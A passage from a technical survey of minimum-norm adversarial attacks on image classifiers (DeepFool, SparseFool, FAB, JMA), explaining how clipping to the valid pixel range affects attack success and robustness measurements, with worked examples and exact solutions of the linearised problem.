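In the two-coordinate example, this correction removes most of the excess. The random start led to a perturbation of norm 0.095. A line search back towards the image shortens it to 0.089, and linearising at that boundary point gives $(0.026,\,0.063)$, which still changes the decision and has norm 0.068, close to the true minimum of 0.067. Without the random start, the correction would have no effect, because DeepFool's own solution at $(0.138,\,0)$ already lies along the gradient there. The cosine is therefore 1, even though the perturbation is about twice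 the minimum. So a cosine of 1 doesn't rule out a shorter perturbation, though a low cosine shows that one probably exists.

### Choosing between one step, several steps and a line search

The choice between one step and many depends on whether the linear approximation gives the wrong length, the wrong direction, or both. We can check the length with the ratio $q$ of the actual to the predicted change in the margin, and the direction with the cosine between $p-x$ and the gradient at a boundary point $p$.

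| What the tests show | What to do |
|---|---|
| $q$ is close to 1 at the full step for nearly all images | take one step with a small overshoot, and test the decision |
| $q$ is far from 1, but the cosine at the boundary is close to 1 | keep the gradient from the image and find the length with a line search |
| the cosine is clearly below 1 | take several steps with a new gradient each time, then search back towards the image |
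| the full step barely lowers the margin, or raises it | take short steps of fixed length, and try random starts |
| the decision depends on several outputs | use the full Jacobian, as JMA does, with short steps if the first one fails |

A single step is also reasonable when speed matters more than the exact minimum, or when the attacker can accept a longer perturbation. If $q$ is steady at about 0.8, a step 25% longer than the linear solution will usually reach the boundary. In a robustness measurement, that fixed margin makes the distances too large on images where $q$ is higher. A line search avoids this with little extra computation.

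A line search needs no new gradients. The attack lengthens the perturbation until the decision changes, then repeatedly halves the interval between the last length that failed and the first that worked. Six halvings reduce the interval to 1/64 of its original width. The decision can change more than once along a line, so a search that starts with one very long step may miss the nearest change. Testing a series of increasing lengths first is safer.

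Recomputing the gradient is worthwhile when the direction is wrong. If the cosine at the boundary is 0.98, correcting the direction should save only about 2% of the length, which matters little for a rough comparison of networks. At 0.8 it should save about 20%, enough to change a ranking. A multi-step attack should also end with a line search from the original image to the final point. This removes the overshoot and may find an earlier crossing on the straight line that the attack's bent path missed.

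## When the valid pixel range changes the result

The tests so far measure the network's response before any clipping. Clipping removes part of the perturbation, and with it part of the drop in the margin. An attack can omit the valid-range constraint only if the lost part of the drop is small.

### The shortfall test

For each pixel value $k$, the excess is the distance by which the perturbed value lies outside the range:

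$$e_k=\max\{0,\ -(x_k+\delta_k),\ x_k+\delta_k-1\}.$$

Multiplying each excess by the size of the margin's gradient at that value, and adding up, gives the shortfall:

$$S=\sum_k \lvert w_k\rvert\, e_k .$$

The shortfall is the part of the predicted drop in the margin that clipping removes. The linear solution moves every value in the direction that lowers the margin, so clipping can only raise the margin. A multi-step attack's total perturbation may move some values the other way. Each term then needs a sign, and the shortfall is the sum of $w_k$ times (clipped value minus unclipped value).

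The shortfall $S$ should be compared with the margin $m$. If $S=0$, the linear solution already gives a valid image and is the smallest valid perturbation under the linear approximation. If $S$ is positive, a margin of $S$ remains after clipping, under the same approximation. DeepFool's 2% overshoot can make up for a shortfall of at most 2% of the margin.

If the excess comes only from values already at 0 or 1, and the other values have room to change, the smallest valid perturbation leaves the blocked values unchanged. The $\ell_2$ distance then grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-s}$ and the $\ell_\infty$ distance by $1/(1-s)$, where $s=S/m$ is the lost share of the margin. A 2% shortfall therefore makes the $\ell_2$ distance only about 1% too short. This hardly affects a robustness score, but the shortfall can still make the clipped perturbation fail.

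On a real network, the linear error and the shortfall add up. If $q$ is the ratio of the actual to the predicted change before clipping, the margin left after clipping is roughly $(1-q)m+S$. Running the network on both the unclipped and the clipped image shows whether clipping or the linear approximation caused a failure, because the difference between the two margins is the real shortfall. If the network takes normalised pixels, the valid range for a channel with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ becomes $-\mu/\sigma$ to $(1-\mu)/\sigma$.

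### A three-pixel example

Suppose an image has pixel values (0.1, 0.5, 0.5), a margin of 0.6 and a margin gradient of (2, 1, 1). The classifier is exactly linear, so only the valid pixel range can cause a failure. All three linear solutions push the first pixel below zero.

| Norm | Linear solution | First pixel before clipping | Margin after clipping | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
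| $\ell_2$ | (−0.2, −0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| $\ell_1$ | (−0.3, 0, 0) | −0.2 | 0.4 | 67% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | (−0.15, −0.15, −0.15) | −0.05 | 0.1 | 17% |

Each solution would bring the margin to zero if the first pixel could go negative. After clipping, none of them changes the decision.

The three-pixel example exaggerates the effect because its first pixel supplies two thirds of the predicted drop in the $\ell_2$ solution and half of it in the $\ell_\infty$ solution. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a single value normally supplies a tiny fraction of the drop under either norm.

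The example also doesn't show which norm loses the most on real images. If the image were (0.5, 0, 0.5), with the same margin and gradient, the $\ell_1$ solution would lose nothing, the $\ell_2$ solution 17% and the $\ell_\infty$ solution 25%, which is the reverse order. When a value is already at 0 or 1 and the step pushes it out of range, clipping removes its whole contribution. That contribution is its share of the sum of squared gradient entries under $\ell_2$, and of the sum of absolute entries under $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_2$ solution therefore loses more than the $\ell_\infty$ solution when the blocked values have gradient entries that are unusually large in magnitude, and less when those entries are unusually small.

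The range can also change which rival class is nearest. Suppose the original image, (0.1, 0.5, 0.5), has a second rival with the same margin of 0.6 and a gradient of (0, 1.6, 1.6). If the range is ignored, the first rival is closer, at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.245 against 0.265. Enforcing the range increases the first rival's distance to 0.3, while the second's stays at 0.265 because its solution does not change the first pixel. The shortfall test should therefore cover the few closest rivals.

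### Sparse perturbations

The clearest evidence that the range matters comes from a test in *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) of the $\ell_1$ version of DeepFool on a VGG-16 ImageNet classifier. The attack fooled the network almost every time while changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Clipping the finished images to the range 0 to 255 reduced the success rate to 13%.

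A rough calculation shows why so few perturbations survive. Under the linear approximation, the $\ell_1$ solution changes only one value, by $m/\lVert w\rVert_\infty$. Suppose the $\ell_2$ distance is 0.15, which is a root-mean-square change of about a tenth of a gray level per value, and the largest gradient entry is 20 times the root-mean-square entry. The one value would then have to change by $0.15\cdot\sqrt{150{,}528}/20\approx 2.9$, but the range from black to full brightness is 1.

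Modas and colleagues also tried clipping inside the attack's loop, after each step, but the results did not improve. The three-pixel example suggests why. After the first $\ell_1$ step and clipping, the first pixel is at 0 and the margin is 0.4. The first pixel still has the largest gradient, so the next step picks it again and pushes it to −0.2, clipping returns it to 0, and the attack makes no further progress. On a real network the gradient changes a little between steps, so the attack may eventually pick another pixel, but it can waste many steps first. SparseFool, which they propose instead, drops a pixel from the search once it has reached the end of its range.

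### Why dense perturbations usually escape

Modas and colleagues explain that most $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks ignore the range without obvious harm because they change almost every pixel by a small amount. Few pixels are likely to leave the range, and clipping those few has little effect. In *JMA*, Tondi and colleagues make a similar assumption. They leave out the range, "trusting that if δ is small the constraint is always satisfied", and do not measure how the final clipping affects the attack.

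The argument requires both small changes and few saturated pixel values, meaning values of exactly 0 or 1. Clipping completely removes any decrease to a value of 0 or increase to a value of 1, however small.

ImageNet photographs usually meet this condition, since Szymkowiak and colleagues found few saturated values in them. If these values have typical gradients and the step pushes half of them outward, the shortfall is about 0.015% of the margin for the median image and below 0.25% for three quarters of images, which is small enough for DeepFool's overshoot to cover easily.

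Values close to the ends of the range add little, because DeepFool's first step on such photographs is typically no more than 0.13 gray levels. A value's gradient would have to be about eight times the root-mean-square gradient for that step to move the value by one gray level. Szymkowiak and colleagues' argument for leaving out clipping covers only random perturbations, in which the largest change is typically about five times the root-mean-square change. Gradients can be more concentrated than that, so an attack needs its own shortfall test.

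*Input margins can predict generalization too*, by Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), comes closest to a direct comparison. They used a version of DeepFool to compute $\ell_2$ distances to the decision boundary for eight groups of trained networks, once with clipping after every step and once without. They then ranked the networks in each group by average distance and measured the rank correlation (from −1 to 1) with test accuracy. For ordinary distances, clipping changed the correlation by less than 0.01 in six groups and by about 0.03 in the other two. The average correlation was 0.094 with clipping and 0.0935 without.

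Clipping mattered more when the search covered only three to eight principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most. An attack confined to a few directions usually has to go farther to reach the boundary, so more pixel values leave the valid range. The average correlation in these searches was 0.66 with clipping and 0.64 without. The largest difference was on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing on black backgrounds, where the correlation was 0.60 with clipping and 0.47 without.

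These results fit the view that ordinary $\ell_2$ attacks on photographs can ignore the valid pixel range, but they are only indirect evidence. A rank correlation stays the same if clipping lengthens every distance by the same factor, so it can't show whether the distances were right.

### Digits and documents

The assumption that few values are saturated fails for images of handwritten digits and printed pages. In MNIST, the background is exactly 0. Suppose that 80% of an image's values are 0, which is roughly true of MNIST, and that their gradients have typical sizes and random signs. The step would push half of these values below 0, so clipping removes 40% of the predicted drop in the margin. The valid $\ell_2$ distance is then 29% longer than $m/\lVert w\rVert_2$, and the valid $\ell_\infty$ distance is 67% longer than $m/\lVert w\rVert_1$.

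These percentages don't depend on the perturbation's size. Halving the margin halves both the step and the shortfall, so the lost share stays at 40%. A small perturbation is therefore no reason to skip the test for images like these.

Random signs are a plausible assumption near the edges of the image. Mouton and colleagues point out that the border pixels of MNIST are 0 in every training image. The training data therefore do not determine the sign of the gradient there. For other background pixels, the signs may follow a pattern, and the shortfall could be larger or smaller than 40%.

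In *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023) show that DeepFool changed the classification of such an image from 7 to 8 but visibly smeared its black background. They also compared two targeted $\ell_2$ attacks on MNIST that an earlier group had proposed. The basic attack solves the linearised problem without constraining pixels to the valid range, then lengthens the perturbation until the clipped image gets the target label. The iterative attack includes the range as a constraint in each linearised problem, moves a tenth of the way to the solution, and recomputes the Jacobian. In 900 attacks on 100 images, the iterative attack needed smaller perturbations.

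The iterative attack also corrects the linear approximation 30 times, which may explain more of this advantage than the range does. Beerens and Higham note that the basic attack behaves much like the first step of the iterative one, which already includes the range. This suggests that most of the gain came from the repeated linearisation. But the basic attack's lengthening step makes up for much of what clipping removes, so the comparison can't show how badly a plain clipped step would do.

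Beerens and Higham also built an attack that changes each pixel in proportion to its original value, so a black pixel stays black. This is stricter than the valid range, which lets an attack brighten the background, but it shows how limits on pixels can change which class is easiest to reach. For images of a 9, the class that required the smallest perturbation was most often 7 (42% of cases) when the attack could brighten the background, and most often 4 (63%) when it could not.

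### Robust networks and many labels

A large perturbation can push pixel values out of the valid range even if they are only close to 0 or 1. If an image's values are spread evenly over the 256 levels from 0 to 255 and its gradients are unrelated to brightness, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of $n$ levels loses about $(n+1)/512$ of the predicted drop.

| Largest change, in steps of 1/255 | Share of predicted drop lost |
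|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 8 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 3.3% |
| 32 | 6.4% |

With DeepFool's 2% overshoot, a clipped step on a perfectly linear classifier would just succeed at a perturbation size of 8/255 and would fail at 16/255. Perturbations of this size are realistic for adversarially trained networks. If no valid perturbation within a budget of 8/255 fools a classifier on an image, the smallest one that does must have an $\ell_\infty$ size above 8/255. In photographs with large dark or overexposed areas, clipping would remove more of the perturbation than the table shows.

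Targeted attacks also need larger perturbations, because the target class is fixed and may not be the nearest. In Tondi and colleagues' 20-label task, with the same fallback step, *JMA*'s successful perturbations were about ten times as large when all 20 labels had to change as when about two did.

Attacks on MNIST need large perturbations, and the images have a black background, so the assumption that small perturbations stay in range is weakest for this dataset. Against an MNIST classifier that uses codewords, *JMA* needed perturbations averaging 16 gray levels to succeed on 95% of images, compared with 2.7 on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of classifier and the same fallback step. Clipping may account for some of the difference, but Tondi and colleagues did not separate its effect from other causes.

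Leaving the range out of a derivation can also affect the code. When a full step fails, *JMA* is supposed to return to where the step began. As printed, its algorithm subtracts the step from the clipped image, which recovers the starting point only if clipping changed nothing. In the three-pixel example, the $\ell_2$ step and clipping take the image to (0, 0.4, 0.4), and subtracting the step gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.1, 0.5, 0.5). This raises the margin from its starting value of 0.6 to 0.8. An implementation should store the starting point and return to it.

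### Two opposite errors

Ignoring the valid pixel range can make a classifier look less or more robust than it is, depending on how the evaluator handles the invalid images.

An evaluator who never clips will tend to report distances that are too short. In the three-pixel example, the unclipped $\ell_2$ distance is 0.245, but the nearest valid image on the decision boundary is 0.3 away. On a real network, the unclipped norm is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the distance to the nearest valid adversarial image, because the misclassified input isn't a valid image.

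Clipping at the end and counting the failures as robustness makes a network look more robust than it is. An evaluator who did this with $\ell_1$-DeepFool would conclude that the VGG-16 resists the attack on 87% of images. But the attack had crossed the decision boundary on nearly all of those images, using values outside the valid range. A valid perturbation may exist nearby that spreads the change lost to clipping over other pixels. In the three-pixel example, all three clipped solutions fail, but darkening the second and third pixels a little more would change the decision.

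Leaving the failures out of the average makes the distance too short for the test set as a whole, because the attacks that still succeed after clipping tend to be on images that need only small changes.

An evaluator who tests a perturbation after clipping but measures it before clipping can report the wrong norm, even when the attack succeeds. Doubling the $\ell_2$ solution in the three-pixel example gives (−0.4, −0.2, −0.2), which reaches the boundary after clipping. Its norm is 0.49 before clipping and 0.30 after, and only the second is the size of the change to the image. Beerens and Higham's formula for the lengthening step returns the unclipped perturbation, so anyone who reuses it should clip the result before computing its norm.

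These errors distort comparisons between classifiers because the more robust classifier needs larger perturbations, which usually lose more to clipping. Unclipped distances therefore tend to understate its advantage, while counting attacks that fail after clipping as evidence of robustness tends to exaggerate it. An evaluator who finds a large shortfall should record those failures as missing results and attack the images again with a method that accounts for the valid pixel range.

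## Solving the linearised problem with the pixel range included

A large shortfall means that the linear solution would not reach the boundary after clipping. The attack can still use the linear approximation, because the linearised problem can be solved exactly even when every pixel value must stay in range. Hein and Andriushchenko derived this solution for all three norms, after noting that the main attacks of the time clipped their results to stay in range.

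### Room to move and the test for infeasibility

To lower the margin, a pixel value must move against the sign of its gradient. Its room $r_k$ is the distance it can move that way before it reaches the end of the range. This is $x_k$ if $w_k$ is positive and $1-x_k$ if $w_k$ is negative. If $a_k$ is the size of the change, then $\delta_k=-\operatorname{sign}(w_k)\,a_k$, and the problem for one rival class becomes

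$$\min_a\ \lVert a\rVert_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k\lvert w_k\rvert a_k=m,\qquad 0\le a_k\le r_k .$$

The largest drop in the margin that the linear approximation allows within the range is

$$M=\sum_k\lvert w_k\rvert\, r_k ,$$

which moves every value to the end of its range. If $M$ is smaller than $m$, the problem is infeasible, which means that no valid image lies on the linearised boundary. Otherwise a solution exists. The test is the same for all three norms.

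Photographs rarely fail this test. With 150,528 pixel values, an average sensitivity of 0.01 and an average room of 0.5, $M$ is about 750, far above a typical margin. The linearised problem is more likely to be infeasible when the attack is allowed to change only a few pixels, or when the gradient is close to zero. Even then, the real network may still have an adversarial example within the range, because the test applies only to the linear approximation.

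### The $\ell_2$ solution

Hein and Andriushchenko start from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems. A shorter argument gives the same result. Pick a number $\lambda\ge0$ and minimise

$$\tfrac12\sum_k a_k^2-\lambda\sum_k\lvert w_k\rvert a_k$$

over all changes within the range. Each pixel value can be treated separately. Its term is a parabola with its lowest point at $\lambda\lvert w_k\rvert$, so the best change is

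$$a_k=\min\{\lambda\lvert w_k\rvert,\ r_k\}.$$

We now choose $\lambda$ so that the predicted drop is exactly $m$. Any other valid perturbation with the same drop has the same second term, so its first term cannot be smaller. This perturbation therefore has the smallest $\ell_2$ norm of all valid perturbations with that drop. Each pixel value changes in proportion to its gradient until it reaches the end of its range, and the remaining values change more to keep the total drop at $m$.

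The remaining task is to find $\lambda$. The predicted drop rises piecewise linearly with $\lambda$, and its slope changes at each $\lambda=r_k/\lvert w_k\rvert$, where the $k$-th pixel value reaches the limit of its valid range.

1. Compute the threshold $r_k/\lvert w_k\rvert$ for every value with a nonzero gradient, and sort the thresholds in increasing order.

2. Go through them in order with two running sums. $B$ is the sum of $\lvert w_k\rvert r_k$ over the values that have run out of room, and $F$ is the sum of $w_k^2$ over the rest. The drop at a threshold $\lambda$ is $B+\lambda F$.

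3. Stop at the first threshold where the drop is at least $m$. With the sums as they stand just before that threshold, the multiplier is $\lambda=(m-B)/F$.

Sorting takes $O(d\log d)$ time and the rest takes $O(d)$, because the running sums avoid recomputing the drop at each threshold. Hein and Andriushchenko's pseudocode does recompute it, and a literal implementation could take over 20 billion operations for a 224 by 224 colour image. Bisection on $\lambda$ also works, because the drop never decreases as $\lambda$ increases.

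### The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ solutions

For $\ell_\infty$, a common limit $t$ replaces the multiplier. Every value with a nonzero gradient moves by $t$ or by its room, whichever is smaller:

$$a_k=\min\{t,\ r_k\},\qquad \sum_k\lvert w_k\rvert\min\{t,r_k\}=m .$$

The thresholds are now the rooms, and the same kind of sorted pass finds $t$. The last line of Hein and Andriushchenko's $\ell_\infty$ algorithm swaps the two directions, so every value moves in the direction that raises the margin. The proof of their lemma gives the correct directions. Any implementation can be checked by confirming that $w\cdot\delta = -m$.

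For $\ell_1$, the solution changes the most sensitive values first, in decreasing order of $\lvert w_k\rvert$. Each value moves to the end of its range until the next full move would lower the margin by more than necessary. That next value moves only as far as needed, and the rest stay unchanged. Shifting any of the change to a less sensitive value would increase the norm.

In the three-pixel example, the image is (0.1, 0.5, 0.5), the margin is 0.6 and its gradient is (2, 1, 1). The rooms are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, so $M=1.2$, which exceeds the margin, and the problem is feasible. For $\ell_2$, the first pixel runs out of room at $\lambda=0.05$, when the margin has dropped by only 0.3. After that, it contributes a fixed 0.2 and the other two pixels must supply the remaining 0.4, which gives $\lambda=0.4/2=0.2$.

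| Norm | Solution without the range | Size | Solution within the range | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | (−0.2, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.245 | (−0.1, −0.2, −0.2) | 0.30 |
| $\ell_1$ | (−0.3, 0, 0) | 0.3 | (−0.1, −0.4, 0) | 0.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | (−0.15, −0.15, −0.15) | 0.15 | (−0.1, −0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 |

The $\ell_1$ solution isn't unique here, because the second and third pixels have equal gradients and can share the 0.4 in any way.

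An attack that may end in any rival class usually doesn't have to solve the problem for all of them. The quick distance $m_j/\lVert w_j\rVert_q$ is never larger than the distance within the pixel range, so the attack can solve for the rivals in increasing order of quick distance and stop when the next quick distance exceeds the smallest within-range distance found so far.

For a nonlinear classifier, the exact solution of the linearised problem may still not change the decision. In their experiments, Hein and Andriushchenko therefore replaced $m$ with a variable required drop. They used binary search to find the value for which the solution of the linearised problem put the image on the network's real boundary.

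### Enlarging the step before clipping

The $\ell_2$ solution can also be written as

$$x+\delta=\operatorname{clip}(x-\lambda w).$$

Without the pixel range, the linear solution is $-\lambda_0w$, with $\lambda_0=m/\lVert w\rVert_2^2$. The exact solution with the range is therefore the same step, scaled by $\lambda/\lambda_0$ and then clipped. The same is true for $\ell_\infty$, where the step is a multiple of $-\operatorname{sign}(w)$. In the three-pixel example, the $\ell_2$ step must be twice as long and the $\ell_\infty$ step a third longer.

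An attack that starts from the original image can therefore skip the sorting and instead enlarge the linear step, clip it to the pixel range, run the network, and repeat until the decision changes. This search follows the same path as Hein and Andriushchenko's binary search and corrects the step length for both the error of the linear approximation and the pixel range.

The search has to change the scale before clipping, not after. Suppose an attack makes the $\ell_2$ step in the example four times as long. Clipping then gives (−0.1, −0.4, −0.4), well past the boundary. A line search from there back to the image ends at (−0.06, −0.24, −0.24), with norm 0.345. This is 15% longer than necessary, because shrinking the clipped perturbation also moves the first pixel away from the end of its range. Reducing the scale before clipping gives the exact solution, with norm 0.30.

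Enlarging the linear step doesn't work for $\ell_1$, because the step changes only the first pixel, which can't move past the end of its range.

This probably also explains why clipping inside the loop of $\ell_1$-DeepFool did not help Modas and colleagues, although they did not test the explanation. In the example, clipping inside the loop does work for $\ell_2$. If the gradient stays the same, two consecutive clipped $\ell_2$ steps equal one longer step with a single clip. With clipping after every step, the attack leaves margins of 0.2, 0.133 and 0.089 and approaches the exact solution.

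### Choosing the scale by norm or by decision

Some attacks need a perturbation of a set size after clipping. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, show how to find the right scale $\eta$ without trial and error. For a direction $\delta$ and a target size $\varepsilon$, they solve

$$\lVert\operatorname{clip}(x+\eta\delta)-x\rVert_p=\varepsilon .$$

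If $r_k$ is now the room in the direction of $\delta_k$, the left side raised to the power $p$ is

$$\sum_k\min\{\lvert\delta_k\rvert^p\eta^p,\ r_k^p\},$$

which is a chain of straight lines in $\eta^p$. Sorting the values by $r_k/\lvert\delta_k\rvert$ and keeping running sums gives $\eta$, much as in the search for $\lambda$. In the three-pixel example, with the $\ell_2$ step as the direction and a target of 0.3, the equation is $0.01+0.02\,\eta^2=0.09$, so $\eta=2$.

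Rauber and Bethge developed the method for attacks that add random noise. These attacks previously found the scale by binary search. The formula is differentiable, so a network can be trained through the rescaling. When applied to the negative gradient, the method gives the largest predicted drop in the margin for a given $\ell_2$ budget while keeping the image within the pixel range. It therefore solves the linearised problem for a fixed budget, whereas Hein and Andriushchenko's method solves the minimum-norm problem.

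No scale works if $\varepsilon$ is larger than the norm reached when every value with a nonzero $\delta_k$ is at the end of its range, and the printed code then stops with an index error. The method also covers only finite $p$. The $\ell_\infty$ case is simpler, since the scale is $\varepsilon$ divided by the largest $\lvert\delta_k\rvert$ among the values with at least $\varepsilon$ of room.

For $\ell_1$, enlarging a one-pixel step can't use up the budget, so a fixed-budget attack needs a different step. *Mind the box* (2021) shows that including the range makes the steepest $\ell_1$ step less sparse, and that the number of changed values depends on both the gradient and the image. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they can move by 0.5 on average before leaving the range, so a budget of 20 is used up after changing about 40 values.

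The right size for a minimum-norm perturbation isn't known in advance, so the attack sets the scale by testing the classifier's decision. The basic attack that Beuzeville and colleagues proposed in 2021, and that Beerens and Higham later tested, tries a series of closely spaced scales and clips each result. If only one rival class limits the solution, this search follows the path of exact solutions to the linearised problem with the pixel range included.

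The attack stops searching when the perturbation, measured before clipping, becomes longer than the image's own $\ell_2$ norm. The search is therefore shorter for a dark image than for a bright one. In the three-pixel example, the limit is 2.9 times the linear step, which is enough, but an image with more values near zero could need a larger limit.

The iterative attack, which Beuzeville and colleagues also proposed, needs no enlarging to stay in range. Each step finds the valid point on the target's side of the linearised boundaries that is closest to the original image, rather than to the current point. The attack then moves a tenth of the way there, which keeps every pixel in range because a weighted average of two valid images is also valid.

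In an untargeted comparison on MNIST, Beerens and Higham also applied the same search over scales, with clipping, to DeepFool and PGD. The iterative attack still needed the smallest perturbations, but only by a slight margin. They attribute this advantage to the choice of target outputs and the repeated linearisation, not to the pixel range. Their network had only 100 hidden units, but the result fits the argument that an $\ell_2$ attack can recover most of what clipping removes by enlarging the step first.

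### SparseFool

SparseFool needs a real $\ell_1$ solver, because enlarging can't help it. Its solver works on one pixel value at a time.

1. Among the values not yet used, pick the one with the largest gradient.

2. Move it as far as necessary to reach the linearised boundary on its own.

3. Clip it to the range and mark it as used.

4. If the point has not reached the linearised boundary, repeat with the next value.

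In the three-pixel example, the first pixel would have to move by 0.3 but stops at 0.1. The second then moves by 0.4, which gives (−0.1, −0.4, 0). Hein and Andriushchenko's sorted method finds the same solution. The printed algorithm does not test for infeasibility. If the problem is infeasible, the algorithm would run out of values without reaching the boundary, so an implementation should check $M$ first.

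SparseFool also linearises at a better point than the original image. It runs the $\ell_2$ version of DeepFool to find a point near the decision boundary and takes the gradient there. It then solves the $\ell_1$ problem of moving the current image to the flat surface through that point. If the classifier's decision doesn't change, SparseFool repeats these steps from the new image. Modas and colleagues found that aiming beyond the boundary made the attack succeed more often and in fewer rounds, but changed more pixels.

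On ImageNet, SparseFool fooled all four networks on every test image. For VGG-16, the median perturbation changed 0.18% of the pixels, or about 90 in a 224 by 224 image. The $\ell_1$ version of DeepFool changed about a fifth as many on average, but only 13% of its perturbations worked after clipping. The comparison suggests that valid sparse perturbations usually exist but require changing more pixels. It doesn't isolate the effect of the solver, because SparseFool also computes its gradient near the boundary and can target a point beyond it.

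As a control, Modas and colleagues took the median number of values SparseFool changes in each colour channel and set that many randomly chosen values to 0 or 255. This fooled VGG-16 on 18.2% of images, so the choice of pixels accounts for most of SparseFool's success.

The same solver also works with limits narrower than the full pixel range. Modas and colleagues tested this on 100 images with a ResNet-101, letting each pixel value change by only a set amount. The attack always succeeded, and widening the limits beyond about 25 levels out of 255 hardly reduced the number of changed pixels.

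### FAB

FAB uses the exact solution at every iteration, for all three norms. Croce and Hein designed the attack to correct two weaknesses of DeepFool, which clips to the pixel range after projecting and does nothing in its steps to stay close to the original image.

1. Compute the margins and their gradients at the current point $x_i$, and choose the rival with the smallest quick distance $m_j/\lVert w_j\rVert_q$.

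2. Find the valid point on that rival's linearised boundary that is closest to $x_i$, using the exact solution. If the problem is infeasible, move every value with a nonzero gradient to the end of its range instead.

3. Do the same from the original image $x$, with the same linearised boundary. The margin to remove is now the predicted one at $x$, which is $m(x_i)+w\cdot(x-x_i)$.

4. Take a weighted average of the two points. The weight of the second is

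$$\alpha=\min\left\{\frac{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p}{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p+\lVert\delta_{\text{orig}}\rVert_p},\ \alpha_{\max}\right\},$$

where $\delta_i$ and $\delta_{\text{orig}}$ are the moves from $x_i$ and from $x$. Lengthen both moves slightly before averaging, and clip the result.

5. If the decision has changed, record the point if it is the closest so far. Then move a tenth of the way back towards $x$ and continue from there.

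Both points in step 4 lie on the linearised boundary and within the range, so their average would too if the moves were not lengthened. The weight is small when $x_i$ is already near the boundary, because the linear approximation is then accurate near $x_i$ but may be poor at $x$. Croce and Hein capped the weight at 0.1 and lengthened the moves by 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, they capped the weight at 0.05 and lengthened the moves by 30%.

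The backward move in step 5 reflects the main difference in purpose between FAB and DeepFool. DeepFool stops at its first success, while FAB keeps crossing the boundary at points closer and closer to the image. Most runs had 100 iterations, each with two forward passes and one backward pass through the network. Later runs can start from random points half as far from the image as the best adversarial example so far.

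FAB ends with a short search on the line between the original image and the best point $z$. If $g$ is the new class's lead over the original class, positive at $z$ and negative at $x$, a linear network would reach the boundary at

$$z-\frac{g(z)}{g(z)-g(x)}\,(z-x).$$

Croce and Hein print a plus sign in the denominator, which would usually move the point away from the image. This search also shrinks the perturbation after clipping, so it can move pixels away from the ends of their ranges. This increases the norm only a little if FAB has overshot only slightly. In the three-pixel example with 5% lengthening, the search gives a norm of 0.303 instead of 0.300.

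Step 1 of FAB still ignores the range, because it chooses the rival by the quick distance. In the earlier example with a second rival, FAB would first choose the rival that is farther away when the range is included. On a dataset with few classes, solving the range problem for the nearest few rivals would avoid this with little extra computation.

### How much the exact solution helps

Croce and Hein compared the average size of successful perturbations on six networks. "Robust" in the table means adversarially trained in the norm shown.

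| Network | DeepFool, $\ell_2$ | FAB, $\ell_2$ | DeepFool, $\ell_\infty$ | FAB, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.078 | 0.066 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$-robust | 4.95 | 1.12 | 0.508 | 0.326 |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$-robust | 3.10 | 2.24 | 0.249 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$-robust | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
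| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$-robust | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.026 | 0.019 |

FAB finds smaller perturbations than DeepFool in every case, but probably not mainly because it accounts for the pixel range. Clipping should hurt DeepFool more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, because MNIST's black background pixels are already at the lower limit of the range. Yet on the standard networks, DeepFool's $\ell_2$ perturbations are only 13% larger than FAB's on MNIST, compared with about 33% on CIFAR-10.

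Random restarts explain part of the largest gap. On the $\ell_\infty$-robust MNIST network, robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5 was 93.0% under DeepFool, 47.0% under FAB with one start and 12.2% with 100 starts. Restarts hardly mattered on the standard CIFAR-10 network, where the corresponding figures at a budget of 0.2 were 51.2%, 42.4% and 41.8%.

Croce and Hein also tested FAB with some of its parts removed, on the $\ell_\infty$-robust MNIST network. The pull towards the original image, the backward move and the restarts each improved the attack. But every version kept the exact projection, so the test doesn't measure how much the projection contributes. Comparing FAB with a version that only clips would measure this.

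The $\ell_1$ results show that keeping a perturbation in range doesn't guarantee that it is small. SparseFool and FAB both respect the range, but across the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, average robust accuracy was 64.5% under SparseFool and 29.5% under FAB with 100 restarts. SparseFool stops at its first success, and Modas and colleagues judge it by the number of changed pixels and by speed. It finds sparse, valid perturbations quickly, but their $\ell_1$ norm is a poor estimate of the minimum.

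Later attacks outperform both DeepFool and FAB. Cinà and colleagues rank attacks by how close their perturbation sizes come to the smallest that any tested attack found, with 100% as the best possible score. Each attack may use 2000 forward and backward passes per image. FAB is not among the top five for any norm on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but the FAB code they examined makes two backward passes where one is enough, so it reaches the limit sooner. One DeepFool implementation scored 40.6% for $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, where the best attacks reached 92.9%, although it stopped after about a quarter of the allowed passes. The exact solution is therefore a good way to take one linearised step, but an attack can measure distances well without it.

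### Several output conditions at once

A targeted attack may have to remove the leads of several classes together, and a multi-label attack may have to change several outputs. Let $L_i$ be the lead of class $i$ over the target, with gradient $g_i$. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the linearised problem is

$$\min_\delta\ \tfrac12\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_i+g_i\cdot\delta\le0\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d .$$

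This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear conditions. Without the range, it is the problem that JMA solves by non-negative least squares. With the range, the argument for a single condition still gives the form of the solution:

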